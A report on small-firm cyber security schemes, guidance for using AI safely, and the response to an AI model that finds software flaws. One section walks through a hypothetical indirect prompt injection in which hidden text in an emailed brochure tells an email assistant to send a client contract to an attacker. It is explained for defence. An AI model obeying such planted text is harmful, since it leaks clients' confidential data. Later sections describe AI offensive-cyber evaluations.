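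CISA (2025) reported that the goals had most effect in healthcare, water, communications and government services, and noted that it had strong partnerships with all four sectors. Sector bodies also helped. WaterISAC, for example, had repeatedly encouraged water utilities to use the goals (*Cyber Resilience*, 2025). But every organisation in the data had enrolled for scanning, so the results are weak evidence about small utilities that have never dealt with CISA.

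In December 2025 CISA released *Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure*. ExecutiveGov reported that it added goals on leadership, outside suppliers, communication during incidents and "zero trust", an approach in which a network checks every request, even from its own users. These additions are reasonable for a power company, but they make the list harder for a small operator to finish. Cyber Essentials, by contrast, still has five controls after 12 years.

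Australia has one list for organisations with IT staff and a shorter one for everyone else. The Essential Eight, from the Australian Signals Directorate, covers patching applications, patching operating systems, multi-factor authentication, limits on administrator rights, control over which programs may run, limits on Microsoft Office macros, safer settings in programs such as browsers, and regular backups. Someone has to maintain the list of permitted programs, which a café cannot reasonably do. The directorate's guide for small businesses therefore starts with three steps: turning on multi-factor authentication, updating software and making backups. Cyber Essentials recommends backups but does not include them in its five controls, which concentrate on keeping attackers out. A firm that can manage only three things would probably be better off with the three Australian steps.

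### Knowing about the scheme and using it

Cyber Exchange's *Government publishes annual cyber security breaches survey* reported that awareness of Cyber Essentials among UK businesses fell from 16% in 2022 to 12% in the 2025 survey. Awareness then rose to 17% in the 2026 edition. The table compares awareness in that edition with certificates issued in the year to June 2026. The certificate rates come from CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), which analyses the official counts.

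| Employees | Had heard of the scheme | Certificates per 100 businesses | Basic fee before VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 14% | 1.4 | £320 |
| 10 to 49 | 25% | 7.4 | £440 |
| 50 to 249 | 56% | 24 | £500 |
| 250 or more | 64% | 52 | £600 |

The rates are upper limits, because one organisation can hold several certificates and the counts appear to include charities and public bodies. Publicity alone would still not close the gap. There were about eight certificates for every ten large businesses that had heard of the scheme, but only one for every ten of the smallest businesses that had. Doubling awareness among the smallest firms would raise their certification rate from 1.4% to 2.9%, if the same share of those aware of the scheme went on to certify.

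Certificate counts do not support DSIT's survey finding that 12% of businesses with 10 to 49 employees held Cyber Essentials, up from 5% a year earlier. Certificates issued to firms of that size rose by about 19% over the year, and there were too few for 12% of them to hold one. Some respondents may have confused having the controls with holding the certificate, and only 507 firms of this size took part. For large businesses, the survey figure of 35% is lower than the 52% based on the count, probably because large groups often buy several certificates.

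More businesses report having the controls than hold the certificate. In the survey, 24% of businesses reported controls in all five areas, compared with 21% a year earlier and 29% in 2020/2021. The share was half among medium-sized businesses and 70% among large ones. A business with the controls but no certificate may be just as safe, so certificate numbers understate how widely businesses follow the advice. However, nobody checked the survey answers.

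### Whether certified firms suffer fewer attacks

Desk studies of the controls are encouraging. In a 2015 study summarised by Pye Tait Consulting, researchers worked out that the controls would deal with 99% of a set of 200 flaws that attackers could use over the internet. A 2019 study of 20 small and medium-sized firms found 137 flaws that affected at least one firm. The controls dealt fully with 69% of these and partly with 29%. These results describe what the controls can do when a firm applies them properly, and certified firms may not achieve the same.

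For the official evaluation of the scheme in practice, Pye Tait surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate, between October and December 2023. It asked about confidence, understanding and behaviour rather than counting attacks, because many firms have none in a given year and others keep them quiet. Of the current and former certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection, and 91% said the scheme had made them more confident of withstanding a common attack.

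Confidence was a poor measure, because organisations that had never certified were about as confident as certificate holders. The evaluators suspected that the uncertified ones were overconfident, and some certified firms said that the process had exposed weaknesses they had not known about. One large business found 500 to 600 end-of-life machines that it thought would otherwise have gone unmonitored. But certificate holders thought they would have adopted the controls anyway, with average ratings between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10. Either the certificate changed little, or holders were overrating themselves and their other answers are suspect too.

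The two groups also differed in ways the evaluators could not remove. Certification bodies passed the survey link to their customers, and satisfied customers may have been more willing to answer. For the uncertified group, interviewers telephoned 8,845 organisations to get 491 responses. The evaluators adjusted the results for size and location but did not match individual firms. They had considered surveying firms before and after certification, which would have been a better test, but chose the comparison group partly because it was quicker.

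Ministers relied more on insurance data. The NCSC reported that certified organisations were 92% less likely to claim on cyber insurance. An earlier figure, based on 2022 data, showed 80% fewer claims than among uncertified organisations with the same policy. In a speech for the scheme's tenth anniversary, the cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, said the government had always believed that the scheme improved security and could "now prove that it does" (UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*). The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported that attacks in Britain were at record highs. The insurance figures do not prove that the scheme improves security, but the record highs do not count against it, since most firms were not certified.

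The difficulty is selection bias, because careful firms are more likely to certify and would have had fewer attacks anyway. Suppose careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim each year and careless firms a 10% chance, whether or not they are certified. If nine in ten certified firms are careful, 1.9% of certified firms claim each year. If only one in ten uncertified firms is careful, 9.1% of uncertified firms claim. Certified firms then make 79% fewer claims, even though certification has no effect in this example.

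Real firms probably do not divide so sharply, so some of the 80% is likely a true effect. A second problem affects the 92% figure, which came from the provider of the insurance included with the certificate. Uncertified firms must have got their insurance another way, and firms that choose to buy it may expect to need it. Certified firms get theirs automatically and may forget they have it, and DSIT found that 22% of businesses did not know whether they had cyber insurance. Firm size may instead make certification look less effective, because larger firms report more attacks and are more likely to certify.

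A more persuasive case involves firms that did not seek certification on their own. One of Britain's largest wealth managers asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to certify to Cyber Essentials Plus, and security incidents fell by around 80%, according to the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs*. Asking every business removes much of the selection bias, but the businesses may have made other changes at the same time, and the NCSC gives no comparison with a similar uncertified network. A fair test would offer free certification to a random half of a group of small firms and count incidents in both halves for a year or two.

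### What gets small firms to adopt the controls

Contracts have the clearest effect. In the 2023 survey, 35% of certificate holders said they had first certified mainly because a government contract required it, the most common reason given. In the year to June 2026, firms cited a commercial contract for 12% of certificates and a government contract for 11%, according to figures in CyberSmart's analysis. Two years earlier, government contracts were slightly ahead. The most common reason, at 40%, was to give customers confidence. CyberSmart classes this as the firm's own choice, though some of those customers had probably hinted that they wanted certification.

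More businesses could require their suppliers to have Cyber Essentials, since only 3% do. Among large businesses, the share rose from 10% to 26% in a year. Leading banks, including Barclays and Lloyds, have issued a joint statement with the NCSC promoting the scheme in supply chains. Companies that sign the Cyber Resilience Pledge agree to require it from suppliers where the risk warrants it. Action 2000's pledge before the year 2000 relied on goodwill, whereas a supplier that fails to meet a purchasing rule can lose the contract. Such rules do not affect hairdressers or cafés, whose customers do not check for certification.

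Insurers have had less influence on certification than their position suggests. A charity told DSIT's interviewers that cover would be "prohibitively expensive" without the certificate, but firms gave an insurer's requirement as the reason for only 2% of certificates. One explanation is that most insured firms have cyber cover as part of a general business policy, for which the insurer may ask few questions about security. Only 8% of the smallest firms have a separate cyber policy. The most common reason businesses gave for having no cyber insurance was that they did not know it existed.

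IT providers reach far more small firms. In late 2025, 44% of firms with one to nine employees had an outside security provider, up from 39% a year earlier, as did 64% of those with 10 to 49. Some providers look for and fix flaws, and some encourage clients to certify. Over the same year, the share of the smallest firms that required two-factor authentication rose from 35% to 43%. Providers may have caused part of this rise, though the survey did not test that. Providers also have a commercial interest, as do certification bodies, which can sell consulting as well as carry out assessments.

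Safe default settings require the least from the firm, because the supplier makes the change. Google automatically turned on a second login step for more than 150 million people in 2021, and reported that break-ins to their accounts fell by half. Google was judging its own product, and other things may have changed during the year. Still, because the users had not volunteered, this is better evidence than comparing careful customers with careless ones. A very small organisation in the Cyber Essentials evaluation described a similar advantage with patches, since Windows would install an update itself if staff had not done so within seven days.

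A free scan can find an exposed system that a firm had forgotten, but someone still has to repair it. Local advisers can help with repairs, and Britain launched a Cyber Advisor scheme in 2023 to provide such advice, according to the NCSC brochure *Cyber Essentials*. In the evaluation, 10 of 33 interviewed organisations said that their certification body regularly gave useful advice, so some firms already get advice with their certificate.

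Many owners will not look for help, because they think they are too small for attackers to bother with. The NCSC has tried to correct this belief (Cyber Exchange's *NCSC launch National Cyber Resilience Campaign*). Automated attacks can reach organisations of any size, because the program tries every address it can find. The owners' lack of concern is more reasonable when it comes to cost, since the typical small business that had an incident lost no money from its worst one of the year.

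### Objections to the schemes

Critics of certificates say that firms learn to pass the test, and IASME found examples. In a small number of Plus assessments, the assessor found updates missing from the sampled devices, and the organisation updated only those devices and passed. Under the April 2026 rules, the assessor tests a second random sample as well as the first, and an organisation that fails again also loses its basic certificate. This closes one loophole at the more expensive Plus level, but at the basic level the assessor still relies mainly on the firm's word, and a firm can stop updating the day after it gets the certificate. A director now has to sign a promise to maintain the controls all year, which may lead some directors to ask who is doing the updates.

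Cost is a more serious objection for small firms. About 2.3% of firms with 10 to 49 employees lose £4,000 or more to an attack each year. Even if certification prevented all these losses, they would have to average at least about £19,000 for the £440 fee to pay for itself. Firms with old equipment also face a larger expense than the fee. A small health and social care business told DSIT that it could not find "18 grand" for new computers, and a large manufacturer said that its machines relied on old software that would not comply.

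A firm that needs the certificate to win a £20,000 contract can easily justify the fee. A firm whose customers don't require it can apply the controls without certifying, since IASME publishes the questions for free. Of the organisations that had never certified, 13% had used the scheme's guidance to improve their security. The NCSC also offers a free Cyber Action Toolkit for sole traders and other beginners. The free route is probably proportionate for most very small firms.

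The schemes also leave the work to customers when the fault lies with the supplier. A medium-sized wholesaler told DSIT that its new customer database did not support multi-factor authentication, a problem it had raised before buying the product anyway. Cyber Essentials would not fail the firm for this, because the rule covers only services that offer the feature, but the customer records would be no safer. Where a supplier sells the feature as an extra, the customer has to buy it or fail the assessment. The government responded in May 2025 with a voluntary Software Security Code of Practice for suppliers, but a supplier can ignore it and keep charging for the feature. Advising customers to check before they buy is sensible, but the advice will stay weak until suppliers have to build in such protection, since a small firm may have no better product to choose.

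### Cuts to free help

Free help shrank in the United States in 2025 and 2026. After federal funding for the Multi-State ISAC ended and fees replaced free membership, the centre lost about 70% of its members within eight months. CISA, which runs the free scanning, had about 1,000 fewer employees by September 2026. It still published the new performance goals, because publishing a list costs much less than employing people to answer questions and notice when a town's server is exposed. Towns that left the centre can still download the goals, but they have fewer people to call about them.

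Cyber Essentials is less vulnerable to budget cuts because the firms that certify pay for it, and it costs the government very little to run. The number of certificates rose by almost 20% in the year to June 2026. Charging firms also helps to explain why so few of the smallest ones take part. Paying the £320 fee for all 1.15 million UK businesses with one to nine employees would cost about £370 million a year, not including help to fix the problems the questionnaire found.

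## Guidance on using AI safely, from ChatGPT to early 2026

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and office staff soon began using it to draft letters and summarise documents. No industry body had common advice ready. Unlike the date fault and Log4j, which were in equipment that firms already owned, ChatGPT was available to anyone with a web browser. An architect who pasted a client's contract into ChatGPT for a summary sent it to another company's computers, and the practice's asset inventory would not show this.

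Advisers had no patch to recommend and no deadline to work towards. Firms whose staff used chatbots needed rules about what to paste into them and when to trust the answers, while companies building products on large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, needed technical advice on protecting those products. Most of the guidance published over the next three years was for builders. Advice on AI that finds flaws in other software became urgent only in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview.

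The quickest useful advice for ordinary users was a March 2023 blog post in which the NCSC warned people not to put sensitive information into public chatbots, or ask them anything that would cause trouble if it became public. It appeared a little over three months after ChatGPT's release, and a ten-person firm could follow it the same day.

### A list that began as a weekend's work

In spring 2023 Steve Wilson, chief product officer at the security company Contrast Security, could not find a comprehensive resource on the weaknesses of language models. He drafted a list alone over one weekend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*. Wilson admitted in his O'Reilly book, *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, that the draft was "primarily machine generated". He developed it through the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP),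 a non-profit whose top-ten list for web applications dates from 2001.

Wilson set an eight-week timetable. He told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that publishing something mattered most because software teams had so little guidance. More than 100 active contributors joined him. The list that an AI had drafted in a weekend had little authority, but it gave them something specific to correct. Five weeks after announcing the project, OWASP (2023) released a half-finished draft, version 0.5. Paganini (2023), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM (Large Language Model) applications is out!*, reported version 1.0 on 3 August, eight months after ChatGPT's release. OWASP's *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (2023) explained that by October the group had dealt with 35 suggestions from readers and issued a revision.

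OWASP has kept revising the list. OWASP (2026) released the latest edition on 3 August 2026, for developers, software architects and security teams. SC Media, a security trade publication, gives the ranking:

1. prompt injection, where text given to a model makes it behave in ways its developer did not intend
2. disclosure of sensitive information
3. excessive agency, where a model has more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires
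4. supply chain risks
5. poisoning of data or models
6. unbounded consumption, where unlimited use runs up costs or stops a service
7. misinformation
8. exposure of hidden context, such as a developer's private instructions
9. weaknesses in how a system stores and retrieves documents for the model
10. careless handling of the model's output.

The order of OWASP's top ten reflects practitioners' judgement as well as recorded incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP conceded that prompt injection would not make the list on incidents alone. It argued that teams defend against the risk so heavily that few successful attacks reach a public database. This may be true, but the same argument would fit any risk that rarely does harm. Recorded incidents do support the high ranking of sensitive information disclosure.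 They also show misinformation to be one of the most common risks, although it ranks only seventh. A small firm that builds nothing is therefore probably more likely to suffer from leaked client data or a confident wrong answer than from prompt injection, and should not simply start at number one.

### Agencies and committees

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. The framework was ready so soon because Congress had already ordered the work and NIST had issued a second draft in August 2022. As a result, it contains almost nothing specific to chatbots. It divides the work into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (work out where the organisation uses AI and whom it affects), measure (test the risks) and manage (act on the results).

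A supplement on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, followed in July 2024. It covers 12 risks and suggests just over 200 actions. Consultation cut the list to about half its length in the April draft, but it is still far too long for a firm without specialists.

On 27 November 2023 Britain's NCSC and America's CISA released *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, backed by agencies from 18 countries. The 20-page document covers the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems, and is mainly for companies that provide them. In December ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. It covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits, and an organisation can pay an outside auditor for a certificate. The certificate shows that a company manages AI in an orderly way, but not that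 any particular product is safe.

DSIT published a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI in January 2025, and the European standards body ETSI turned it into a technical specification within three months. ETSI (2025) described 13 principles that expand into 72 provisions. The committee could work quickly because it began with a finished text, which built on the joint guidelines, according to the trade association techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. On 8 December 2025 the specification became a full European Standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). One of its definitions still refers to "the voluntary Code", wording left over from the British code.

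The standards meant to support the EU's AI Act have taken much longer. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, which bring together 34 national standards bodies, to start work on them in 2023. Euronews (2025) reported that the August 2025 deadline would slip to 2026. In October 2025 their boards asked for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts and set a new target of the fourth quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

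The table compares the main documents, with months rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Document | Published | Months after ChatGPT | Pages | Written by | Price | What a ten-person firm has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | January 2023 | 2 | 48 | US federal agency | Free | Design its own risk programme |
| NCSC blog post | March 2023 | 3 | A few | UK agency | Free | Keep sensitive information out of public chatbots |
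| OWASP list, version 1.0 | August 2023 | 8 | About 30 | Volunteers | Free | Little, unless it builds AI products |
| Joint guidelines | November 2023 | 12 | 20 | NCSC, CISA and partner agencies | Free | Little, unless it builds AI products |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | 13 | 51 | International committee | About 200 Swiss francs | Write a policy, assess risks, audit itself and hold management reviews |
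| NIST generative AI profile | July 2024 | 20 | About 60 | US federal agency | Free | Choose from just over 200 actions |
| UK code | January 2025 | 26 | Web page | UK government | Free | Much the same as under the ETSI standard |
| ETSI standard | December 2025 | 36 | 16 | European committee | Free | More than 30 duties if it operates an AI system, one if its staff only use one |
| AI Act standards | Target: late 2026 | 46 to 49 | – | CEN and CENELEC committee | Normally sold | Little, unless it supplies AI that the act regulates |

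The last column depends heavily on definitions. Under the ETSI standard, a "system operator" is any business responsible for embedding or deploying AI in its own infrastructure, and an "end-user" is an employee or consumer who uses it. A practice that puts a chatbot on its website is clearly an operator. It has to keep an inventory, analyse threats, test the system before launch, publish a policy for people who want to report flaws, and write plans for incidents and recovery. A practice whose staff type questions into ChatGPT seems to have only end-users, whose single mandatory duty is to protect sensitive data. The practice's role is less clear when it turns on an AI assistant in the office software it already rents. The standard counts companies that install AI for others as operators, so an IT provider could take on most of the duties, and a small firm would benefit from having that in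 writing.

### A hidden instruction in a brochure

Suppose the architects let an AI assistant read their email and project files and send replies. An attacker emails them a product brochure with a sentence in tiny white letters telling the assistant to find the latest client contract and send it to an outside address. When an architect asks for a summary of the brochure, the model receives the request and the brochure as one run of text and can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the rest. If it follows the hidden sentence, the attacker gets the contract without stealing a password. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never uses the assistant directly.

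OWASP's list gives the clearest account of the problem and the most practical defence. It advises builders to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and so to limit what the model can do and what its output can reach. To prevent excessive agency, it recommends giving a model as few tools and permissions as possible. The architects could let the assistant read only the current project's files, and let it draft emails but require a person to press "send". The hidden sentence might still fool the model, but the contract would not go out unless someone approved the email. A small manufacturing or utilities business took a similar approach, telling DSIT in late 2025 that its only AI was a website chatbot, which it kept "very restricted".

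The joint guidelines name prompt injection as an example of an attack on language models, but spread their advice on it over several stages. Builders should restrict the actions that an AI component can trigger, check its inputs and keep records of them. This is useful to a company designing the assistant, because each precaution appears at the stage when the team can still take it, but the architects would mostly learn what to ask their supplier.

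The ETSI standard mentions indirect prompt injection once, in the introduction, and does not explain it. Protection comes from the standard's general provisions. Developers and operators must give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, check and clean data and inputs, and log what the system and its users do. Developers must tell operators about any threats they cannot remove, and operators must tell users. The rule on permissions would protect the architects just as well as OWASP's advice. But a reader who had never heard of prompt injection could not learn from the standard why an assistant that sends email is dangerous.

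The ETSI standard is more useful in a contract than the OWASP list. The practice could require its supplier to conform to the standard, and a companion document from ETSI explains how to check this. A promise to "follow the OWASP list" would be hard to enforce, since the list describes risks and suggests remedies but sets no minimum. A small firm could reasonably use the OWASP list to decide which permissions to switch off, and cite the ETSI standard when it buys the product.

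### The argument over slow consensus

Formal standards can carry legal weight that community lists don't. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, once the Commission has checked a standard for the AI Act and listed it in the EU's *Official Journal*, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity". Authorities then assume the company meets the parts of the law that the standard covers. The ETSI standard is European but gives no such protection under the act. The Estonian standards body, EVS, lists no EU law in its catalogue entry for *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

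Stability is another advantage of a widely agreed standard. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions of OWASP's list, excessive agency rose from sixth place to third and unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth. These changes kept the list current, but a supplier signing a three-year contract needs a text that stays the same. Wide agreement also reduces duplication. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the ETSI standard and withdraw any conflicting standards, so a supplier can work to one text across Europe.

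A standard can be out of date when it appears. The ETSI standard has no provisions specifically for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, although its rule on permissions covers part of the danger. OWASP added advice on agents throughout 2026, and in September it announced a separate control standard for them (OWASP, 2026).

Delay does more harm when a law depends on the standard. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, wrote that the late standards had put the AI Act's timetable in question. Elsewhere, he attributed the delay to a large and complex task, a tight timetable, requirements that no existing standard covered, and the need for agreement in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. The Commission told Euronews that it might offer companies temporary alternatives.

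The consent can also come from a narrower group than it seems, because taking part requires time and expertise. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, includes questions put to the Commission about transparency and the mix of experts on the committee. Smith described heated disputes among the hundreds of experts over working methods, participation and governance. When CEN and CENELEC turned to a small drafting group to save time, they gave up some of the broad participation that had justified the slow process.

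The British route worked better for security than the EU's. Agencies published short guidelines a year after ChatGPT's release, the government turned them into a code, and ETSI turned the code into a standard, so organisations had something to use at each stage. But ETSI had an easier task, because baseline security is a smaller subject than everything the AI Act regulates, and its standard had no legal deadline.

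### What trade associations offered

Business groups mostly helped small firms start using AI and focused less on safe use. The British Chambers of Commerce opened an AI Academy for firms in its network in October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT, according to *Major jump in tech adoption* from ISER, a research institute at the University of Essex. In the United States, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation (2026) was working with local chambers to bring basic AI training to 10,000 small businesses, a small fraction of the country's millions of small employers.

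Enterprise Nation, a British small-business network with 180,000 members, runs a Tech Hub that offers a free assessment, a personal plan, guides and advisers. Almost 90,000 small businesses have used it, according to Enterprise Nation's *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs* (2026). Its partners are Google, Sage, Dell and Square, all of which sell technology to small firms. These companies gain little when a firm decides it does not need their products, though that does not make the advice bad.

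Firms interviewed for the UK government's *AI Adoption Research* wanted more specific help, including government-produced industry standards, training for their own sector, and awareness sessions through groups such as chambers of commerce. An architecture practice asked who would be liable if an AI tool made a mistake in a building design. Neither OWASP's list nor the ETSI standard covers this, because it is a matter of professional duty and insurance. A professional body for architects could answer the question for all practices.

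### Whether small firms have rules for AI

Survey estimates of how many firms use AI differ. In May 2026 Enterprise Nation found that 39% of British firms with fewer than 250 staff used it at least occasionally and 21% used it regularly. *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (Bharier, Etheridge and Morais) found that over half of the firms in a chambers of commerce survey were using AI in early 2026, mostly generic tools such as ChatGPT. A survey for the OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) put the share at 61%, but Inc. Arabia notes that it reached firms through online platforms and so favoured those already comfortable with technology. DSIT's survey is a better guide to all businesses because it used a random-probability sample. It found that 21% had adopted some AI tools by late 2025.

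Far fewer had rules for AI. DSIT asked the 31% of businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI whether they had security practices to manage its risks. Of these, 24% did, or about 7% of all businesses. Another 38% planned to introduce them within a year, and 31% had no plans to. Even if all the firms with practices had already adopted AI, about two-thirds of adopters would have had none. The true share is probably higher, because some firms write the rules before they buy the tools.

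The OECD's *Generative AI and the SME Workforce*, an earlier international survey, found much the same. Of the more than 5,000 small and medium-sized firms interviewed in seven countries in late 2024, 31% were using generative AI. A third or fewer of those users were training staff, setting internal guidelines or looking into the legal issues. Only 2% of firms banned generative AI.

Staff had often started using AI before their organisations gave them guidance. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation's May 2026 survey of 1,070 workers at small businesses, 19% said adoption came mostly from employees exploring tools on their own, while 11% credited guidance from the organisation. About one in ten had been offered formal training. An organisation's size may matter less for AI policies than for other security measures, as Trinity College Dublin (2026) found that large Irish organisations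 were no further ahead on AI policies than smaller ones.

None of this shows how many small firms used the published guidance. DSIT asked whether firms had practices but not where those practices came from, and a firm may have got its rules from its IT provider. The interviews suggest that the documents had not reached many firms. In October or November 2025, at least eight months after the government published its code, a large travel company told DSIT, "The government needs to establish a standard [AI] framework." The company may have wanted something broader than a security code, but other firms asked for similar reassurance.

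One charity said it used "closed-source AI" to keep its information inside the organisation. But "closed-source" means that the developer keeps the model's inner workings private, and users of such models usually send their data to the developer's computers. An organisation can run an open model on its own machines and send nothing out. The handling of data depends on where the model runs and what the contract allows. A one-page explanation of this would have helped the charity more than any of the formal standards.

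A ten-person firm's rules could also fit on a page. They would list the AI tools staff may use and the client information that must stay out of them, require a person to check facts before anything goes to a client, and bar AI from sending messages or changing files without approval. Writing them might take an afternoon, and they address the leaks and wrong answers that dominate OWASP's incident record.

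Getting such a page to firms is the harder task. When Enterprise Nation asked where they would turn for advice on technology, 64% chose accountants, bookkeepers or business advisers, 56% online search, 36% industry bodies and 22% government. DSIT found that firms most often went to IT providers for security advice, so where owners look for advice on AI depends on whether they see it as a business decision or a security risk. When offered a service that would assess their technology, recommend tools and follow up, 42% said they would use it only if it were free, and 8% would not want it at any price.

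## The first eight weeks after Claude Mythos Preview, April and May 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical software, and Anthropic wanted suppliers to fix their products before others had similar tools. Five days later a group of volunteers published about 30 pages of advice for companies, and governments soon added their own. The volunteers and governments had to write their advice before anyone knew how many patches were coming.

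### Who could use the model

Anthropic built Mythos Preview for general use, and attributed its skill at finding flaws to its skill at understanding and changing software. One flaw it found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, according to a SANS Institute press release (2026). In Anthropic's internal tests, the model produced 181 working exploits for the Firefox browser, compared with two from Claude Opus 4.6, the previous best model. The exploits gave advisers more cause for concern than the flaws, because many flaws had stayed harmless when exploits took more effort to write.

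Anthropic (2026) gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Its 11 launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic announces Project Glasswing, powered by its new frontier model* reported that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to scan their own and open-source software. Anthropic priced the model at $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

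By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic later replaced the single programme with three levels of access that security teams can apply for.

The arrangement resembled the embargo on Spectre and Meltdown, in which a few large companies had months to prepare, but it covered thousands of flaws at once and had no common disclosure date. A small firm could benefit without being a member. When Microsoft or Apple fixed a flaw the model had found, the architects' computers could install the patch overnight. The letting agency's camera company was much less likely to have access, so the agency would have to wait for the company to learn of any flaws in the usual way.

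The volunteer-written briefing noted the same limit. It predicted that other companies' models would match Mythos Preview within months, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would do so within six months to a year. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison nevertheless argued that the restriction was justified. A few months' delay is worth having if suppliers use it to write patches, but customers benefit only if they install them.

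### What the AI Security Institute measured

Most of the early figures came from Anthropic. The main independent test came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In a "capture the flag" challenge, the model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model had been able to complete before April 2025. On easier ones it scored more than 85%, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?*

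The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to complete control. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, according to AppSec Adventures' summary for security staff, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

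A model can look ordinary on single tasks and still stand out on long ones, because errors accumulate. An attacker that gets each step right 90% of the time and cannot retry completes a 32-step attack about 3% of the time. At 96% per step, it completes the attack about 27% of the time. Real attackers can retry, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* pointed out that AISI's simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring. The result therefore does not show that the model could take over a bank whose staff watch the network day and night. A ten-person firm usually has nobody watching its network either, so the caveat is less reassuring for small firms. The sample was also small, and three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from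 about 7% to 65%.

On 13 May AISI reported that a newer version of the model had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be chance, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. AISI had estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it had shortened this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded the faster estimate, and it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Advisers therefore did not know how fast the danger was growing.

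### The advice in order

The NCSC warned of a "patch wave" on 1 May in a blog post by its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave' as AI speeds flaw discovery*. ThaiCERT's *National Cyber Security Centre warns that AI is accelerating vulnerability discovery* (2026) then summarised the warning for readers in Thailand, and Greater Birmingham Chambers (2026), a local business group, published advice based on it for company boards.

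| Date | Days after 7 April | Issuer | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April | 5 | Cloud Security Alliance, SANS, OWASP and the Unprompted conference | First draft of a briefing for heads of security |
| 15 April | 8 | Singapore | Advisory |
| 23 April | 16 | New Zealand | Advisory |
| 1 May | 24 | UK's NCSC | "Patch wave" post for all organisations |
| 1 May | 24 | Cloud Security Alliance and partners | Version 1.0 of the briefing |
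| 6 May | 29 | ThaiCERT | Summary of the NCSC's warning |
| 22 May | 45 | Greater Birmingham Chambers | Advice for boards, based on the NCSC's post |

Australia also published advice in this period, UK financial regulators issued statements, and the NCSC wrote a set of questions for organisations that use AI to look for flaws. The volunteers published 11 days before the later of the two early government advisories and almost three weeks before the NCSC. The local chamber, which small firms in Birmingham were more likely to hear from than any of the others, was the last to publish.

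### A briefing written over a weekend

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes advice on cloud security, was preparing an emergency call for chief information security officers (CISOs) while SANS was preparing a webcast. "Everybody was building their own response, and nobody was coordinating," wrote Rob T. Lee of SANS in *The Mythos CISO Briefing*. On the Friday after the announcement, Gadi Evron, who runs the AI security company Knostic, asked Lee to help with a single document. They worked on it with Rich Mogull, the Alliance's chief analyst, until Sunday night.

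SANS counted more than 60 named contributors and more than 250 CISO reviewers. According to Knostic's *The AI Vulnerability Storm*, the reviewers edited the draft live. The contributors included Jen Easterly, the former director of CISA, and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency. According to Lee, contributors agreed to join within hours. The three lead authors could work this way only because they already knew whom to ask and most of the advice was not new. Lee insisted on describing each risk as a faster version of an existing one.

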